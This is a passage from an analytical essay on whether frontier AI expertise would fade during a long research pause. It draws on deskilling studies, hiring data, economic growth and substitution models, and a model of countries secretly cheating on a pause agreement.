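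Shen and Tamkin tested part of this worry in an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete a short task with a Python library they didn't know. Only some could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest difference on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the task slightly sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

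The experiment measured how well people learned something new over about an hour, so it can't show whether an experienced engineer loses old skills by relying on AI for a year. The result is more worrying for the next generation, because debugging is the skill a laboratory would most need from its staff if it lost the models. People who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who just took the code.

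The best-known evidence about experienced people comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). Doctors still did some examinations without AI, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of the 648 after it.

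Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a loss of six percentage points within months would be alarming. But the researchers did not randomly assign the doctors to work with or without AI, and other things changed at the same time. Critics pointed out that the clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. And three months seems very little time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors used to the AI pointing things out may just have been paying less attention, which would be much quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

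*When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a paper from the Tuck School of Business, presents a model that starts from inattention. It argues that AI does the most damage when it is usually right but sometimes wrong. People check a bad system because they have to, and they lose nothing by not checking a perfect one. When a system is in between, they are tempted to pass its work along unchecked, and they gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. That is a fair description of AI research today, when Claude succeeds at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks by Anthropic's count.

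The Tuck model also assumes that complex skills fade faster than simple ones. Tatel's data on movement skills showed the opposite, so the model may overstate the danger to senior engineers. Senior engineers also still practise deciding what the agents should do and judging the results, which are the parts of the work that AI currently does worst.

### Fewer beginners

AI can also weaken the pool of experts by taking over the tasks that beginners learn from. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic* reported that since early 2025, junior staff had fallen from 21% to 14% of the company's technical employees and from 27% to 9% of its new technical hires. About a third of the company's machine learning managers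 said in April that they were hiring less because of AI.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) recounts that outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. A company that sells AI agents benefits from the impression that they can replace staff. The number of juniors has not fallen. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, so if technical jobs grew at the same rate, it had at least twice as many junior technical staff as before.

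Those juniors may learn less from their colleagues than earlier recruits did, because much tacit knowledge passes between people when they help each other. One employee said that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, and that each question put to Claude is now a "lost bid for human collaboration".

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Enrique Ide uses an economic model to work out what could follow over several generations. People spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Novices do routine tasks for low pay and meet randomly chosen experts while doing them. When novices become experts, their skill equals that of the best expert they met or the quality of their own ideas, whichever is higher. If machines take over some of the routine tasks, novices meet fewer experts, so the best one they meet tends to be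 less skilled.

The resulting loss in the economy's yearly growth, in percentage points, is

Δ*g* = 100 × (1 + *g*) × [1 − (1 − *a x*^(1/*θ*))^(*θ*/*T*)].

Here *g* is the growth rate before automation, *a* is the share of entry-level tasks that machines take over, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge. *T* is the length of each stage, 20 years, and *θ* describes how widely experts differ in skill. Ide sets *g* to 2%, *x* to 65% and *θ* to 0.5. If machines take over 30% of entry-level tasks, *a x*² is about 0.127, and annual growth falls by 0.35 percentage points. If they take over 5%, it falls by 0.05 points.

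In the 30% case, output is about 7% higher after ten years than it would have been without automation, but almost 20% lower after a hundred. If automation goes far enough, tacit knowledge gradually erodes and growth stops. Firms in Ide's model also automate more than is good for society.

Ide presents these numbers as illustrations and leaves out any new junior jobs that AI might create. The numbers cover the whole American economy, but the same mechanism applies to frontier laboratories and would probably work faster there, because they train recruits in a few years rather than twenty. Ide also finds that AI advisers can make up part of the loss by helping experts who learned too little as novices, although they give novices less reason to learn.

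A related model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar has a tipping point. According to MIT's summary, people who work things out for themselves add to a shared stock of knowledge, for instance by posting the solution to a rare bug on a public forum. Very accurate AI removes their reason to do so. Once the stock falls below a certain level, declines in learning and knowledge reinforce each other. The three researchers propose that people stop using AI agents until they have rebuilt the stock, and then limit how accurate the agents may be.

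Both are theories, and employers can respond before things go that far. Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that one law firm found its young lawyers were learning less because AI now wrote the first drafts of some documents. The firm now has them correct those drafts with senior colleagues. A laboratory could do the same with training code.

If the remedy in the second model is right, withdrawing capable models at the start of a long pause might harm human skills less than leaving them in use. Engineers would be out of practice at first, but they would have to write and debug their own code on the small runs that were still legal. Within a few years they would probably be better at it than their predecessors who relied on Claude. People who had AI throughout the pause wouldn't need to learn this, and they could restart easily as long as the models still worked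 and were allowed to help. A laboratory that relied on AI for twenty years and then had to restart without it would be in the worst position.

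## Whether fewer experts would delay a restart

Without help from AI systems, a restart would depend on people who still knew the work or could learn it. Having fewer of them would cause a delay only if the laboratory ran short of people before it ran short of something else, most obviously computing power. Whether that would happen depends on how many people a restart needs and how far extra chips can make up for missing researchers.

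### How small a team could be

The lowest recent number comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Çıtak (2026), in *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*, reported that he thought a dozen or a couple of dozen elite researchers would be enough for a breakthrough in AI. But in the interview, *Biohub* (2026), Zuckerberg was answering a question about how Biohub, the non-profit biology laboratory he founded with Priscilla Chan, competes for AI researchers. He said it didn't need a very large team, and had already explained that its models are smaller than language models because there is less data to train them on. His remark is therefore weak evidence of how many people it takes to build a frontier language model.

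Zuckerberg gave a higher number for Meta's superintelligence laboratory, "50 to 100 people", in an interview described in International Business Times' *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'*. But Fortune (2025) placed Meta's small group of very highly paid researchers at the top of an operation with thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. A restart could do without the product managers, but it would still need people to prepare data and keep the chips running.

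Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, reached a similar view of other companies after off-the-record conversations with their leaders. He found that the core teams that train language models stay small as successful companies grow, and that most employees work on other things. He warns against letting the training organisation get too big, because people who are just "doing stuff" distract the others. A laboratory could therefore lose some of its staff and still train models as quickly.

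OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies were making enormous pay offers in the hope of hiring the "medium-sized handful of people" who will find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). In the same interview he guessed that tens of thousands of people, or even hundreds of thousands, could do this kind of work, and said that some companies were chasing "a few shiny names". Meta was trying to hire his staff at the time, so he had a reason to suggest that they were replaceable. But if he is even roughly right, the world has far more potential researchers than a laboratory needs.

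None of these numbers measures the staff needed for a restart, which would begin by repeating old work. The lowest plausible minimum is Hugging Face's guess that two or three people could pretrain a model like Llama 3. A more cautious minimum is the 168 people credited for Kimi K2, a list that counts people in roughly the same way as the earlier projections of surviving technical staff. After a twenty-year pause, a team of 168 would need 6% of the survivors in the best case and 56% in the worst. No employer could recruit more than half of a scattered, ageing profession, so in the worst case a laboratory could not fill its team even though there would be enough survivors. Five laboratories trying to restart at once with teams of that size would need 840 people.

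However, a few dozen veterans could make a team's main decisions while new graduates did most of the other work, which is closer to how Lambert describes successful teams. Even the worst projection for a thirty-year pause, 55 people, might be enough for one such team if most of them were willing to come back.

### Trading researchers for computing

A team that is large enough to restart might still make slow progress. Economists use a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields, to estimate how much slower. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one:

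*F* = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

*F* is the effective research effort, *K* is the computing available for experiments, *L* is the number of researchers, and *γ* is the weight on computing. The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough extra computing can make up for any loss of researchers. If it is below 1, a shortage of researchers caps progress, however much computing is available. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, as when each bus needs one driver.

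Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, researchers' pay rose sharply compared with the price of computing. If companies responded by using much more computing per researcher, that suggests they could replace researchers with computing. This method gave an estimate of 2.58, which means that substitution is easy.

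But frontier models were also growing, so a realistic experiment took more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu made a second estimate, using as the input the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier scale, and found a *σ* of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that researchers and large experiments can hardly replace each other.

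We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company and year, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also sensitive to method. It fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently, although they describe all their checks as supporting the original results.

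Most people who study this question want to know whether AI systems could rapidly improve themselves without more chips. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, quotes Epoch AI's argument that computing power would soon limit this improvement if *σ* were low. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of *σ* for AI research, but pointed out that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often hard to substitute for one another. Davidson doubts that estimates from ordinary industries are a good guide to AI research.

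He and Epoch AI disagree about what would happen if a laboratory had a huge supply of AI researchers and a fixed number of chips. A restart after a long pause might have the opposite problem, with plenty of chips and few researchers. A low *σ* would limit progress in both cases, because more of the plentiful input would not make up for the scarce one.

Researchers haven't settled whether having fewer experts would delay a restart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour, computing power for experiments and computing power for training as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that computing power for experiments could be a strong complement to researchers, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

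### A tenfold cut in researchers

Suppose a laboratory loses nine-tenths of its researchers and keeps all its chips. For simplicity, researchers and computing have equal weight, and both start at 1. With *σ* at 2.58, the exponent (*σ* − 1)/*σ* is 0.612, and 0.1^0.612 is 0.244. Research effort then falls to (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.244)^(1/0.612), or 46% of the original.

| *σ* | Research effort left | Time to do the same research | Computing needed to make up the loss |
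|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first estimate) | 46% | 2.2 times as long | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | 32% | 3.2 times | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 18% | 5.5 times | No amount is enough |
| 0 (close to the second estimate) | 10% | 10 times | No amount is enough |

With *σ* at 0.5, even unlimited computing would restore research effort to only 20% of its old level. Under one of the two published estimates, a laboratory that had lost 90% of its researchers could make up for the loss in a restart by buying more computing, but under the other it would be stuck at a tenth of its old pace.

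The table probably overstates the delay, because researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising *F* to a power of 1 or less. With a power of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the same research would take 1.5 times as long in the top row and 3.2 times as long in the bottom one.

The formula also treats all researchers as equally good, and the estimates come from years when companies were hiring fast. Nobody has observed what happens when a frontier laboratory loses 90% of its researchers. More importantly, the formula describes the search for better methods, while a restarted laboratory would first have to repeat methods it had already recorded. That takes fewer people, so a shortage of researchers would hurt the laboratory most after it had returned to the old frontier.

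*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took eleven times as many chip-hours to train as DeepSeek-V3, on better chips, and performed no better. If the figures are right (some people doubt DeepSeek's), a team with less efficient methods could match a more efficient one by using far more computing. A restarted laboratory with inexperienced staff might have to do the same.

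Lambert's experience with Tülu 3 also suggests that computing power is usually a tighter limit than staffing. He called it the biggest bottleneck on that kind of project, ahead of finding people willing to persist with data experiments. But he was describing a well-staffed team at a time when many people had the relevant skills.

### What researchers achieved with eight chips

Many good ideas have needed little computing. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is the source of the earlier estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining and estimated how much computing the experiments in each one's original paper had used. He counted both the total FLOP and the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips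 for only a short time.

A limit on total FLOP equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would also have allowed about half of the 36 improvements. The inventors of the transformer used a single machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the improvements took a negligible number of FLOP, in several cases because the new method gave exactly the same answer as the old one but faster or with less memory. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. Researchers used the equivalent of about 50 H100s for ZeRO, which splits the data structures needed to train a model among many chips.

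People may have been the scarce input, since many organisations could have afforded eight good chips but few came up with these ideas. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so he missed failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helped at full scale. Scher cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the size of the training run. A researcher with eight chips could invent such a method without being able to tell how valuable it was.

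The computing used to develop each new improvement has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding improvements that took a negligible number of FLOP. Barnett calculates that if the trend continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for an entire training run. Small groups may therefore contribute less in future than they did in the years he studied.

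A restarted laboratory would not have to rediscover the 36 improvements, because they are all published. Barnett's results are more relevant to research during the pause. If a few people kept working on new methods with a handful of chips, legally or not, the laboratory might restart with better methods than it had when it stopped.

### Cheaper computing during the pause

Chips may keep improving while researchers are out of practice. Barnett uses an estimate that training performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as much computing after about three and a half years, and ten times as much after about nine. Cheaper chips alone would therefore make up for a tenfold loss of researchers before a ten-year pause ended if *σ* is 1 or higher, but would never do so if *σ* is 0.5 or lower.

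Cheaper computing would help a laboratory get back to the old frontier whatever the value of *σ*. The training run for Grok-3, the largest known as of early 2025, would take 100,000 H100s about three and a half months at half their peak speed. If computing per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year for ten years, the same money would then buy enough to do the run in about eight days. A failed run would waste days of work instead of months. Engineers would also have less need to keep a single run going for months, a skill that is among the hardest to practise during a pause.

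All this assumes that companies keep making better chips. The treaty that Scher and others drafted would have governments control chips as well as research, and governments might restrict research on chip design too. If chip making stalled for decades, a restart would have to wait for factories, and the shortage of AI researchers might hardly matter.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how growing computing power would affect a pause between two rival countries. Both countries stop when one is six months behind the other. The model estimates how long the follower would take to reach the level where the leader stopped if it secretly resumed work. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month.

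Gan assumes that each country's computing doubles every six months during the pause, and that a country has to quadruple its research computing to double its research speed. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. After the two-year wait, the leader would have about half as much time to notice and respond, even though the follower would be no closer to the leader's level of technology when it began cheating.

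In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs to the two countries after about 19 months. He chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, and the 19-month result depends heavily on them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign.

Gan's equations don't include human researchers. His scenario begins once AI systems have automated machine-learning engineering, and the follower's programme immediately returns to full speed. If people still did the research, lost skill would offset some of the growth in computing. Two years of Gan's assumed growth would quadruple research capacity, so lost skill would have to slow the follower's own research by three-quarters to keep the catch-up time at 12 months. Even at the fast rate of departure used earlier, with half the people leaving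 every five years, only about a quarter would have left after those two years.

The result changes if computing grows only 1.3-fold a year. Research capacity would then rise by 30% in two years, and losing about a quarter of that capacity would cancel the gain. If research speed were proportional to the number of people, departures and better chips would roughly offset each other. Whether lost expertise can outweigh progress in computing therefore depends at least as much on chip policy as on how fast people forget.

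Lost expertise could also make the agreement less stable. In Gan's model, if the leader needs one month to restart after it catches the follower cheating, the agreement can last only about 15 months instead of 19, and if it needs two months, only about 11. A leader that had disbanded its teams would probably need much longer than two months, while a country that had been cheating would have a team that was still in practice. A government that honoured the agreement would therefore have a good reason to keep its experts working together.

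### Three views of what lost expertise would do

One view is that lost expertise would prolong a pause beyond its official end. This would follow if MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about nuclear weapons also held for AI. Tacit knowledge would then fade during the pause, and a restarted laboratory would have to spend time relearning it because documents, chips and money couldn't fully replace it.

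The claim that nothing else could fully replace the lost knowledge is the most doubtful part of the argument. It holds for the search for new methods only if *σ* is low or chips improve slowly. It holds for the return to the old frontier only if inexperienced people can't repeat the recorded work with cheaper computing, and DeepSeek's early progress suggests that good ones can. The argument also doesn't include an estimate of how long relearning would take. A two-year delay would matter a great deal after a five-year pause but much less after a fifty-year one.

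Zuckerberg said that technical people who move into management still think of themselves as technical six months or a year later, although their knowledge has been decaying. This seems to support the idea that such knowledge fades, but he blamed the decay partly on how fast the field moves, and a pause would slow the field down.

The opposite view is that the know-how can no longer be contained. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* comes close to this view, arguing from DeepSeek's success that even the most effective hardware controls couldn't completely stop language models from improving. Barnett likewise concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the development of better methods, though he thinks combining those limits with laws could work.

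Both rely on evidence from years when thousands of researchers worked openly and learned from each other. That evidence is a good reason to expect progress to continue if governments restrict only chips, but a much weaker reason to expect skills to survive if most researchers stop working.

Scher is instead interested in the size of the pool because a small one makes a ban on research easier to monitor, even if no one forgets anything.

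The small pool would help inspectors most in the early years, when they could start from the staff lists of known companies. After two or three decades, many of the people on those lists would have retired, and inspectors would have to look for newcomers who had never worked at a frontier laboratory. Scher also limits his point to a world where humans still do most of the research. AI systems that could do the research would be much harder to track, because anyone who has one can copy it.
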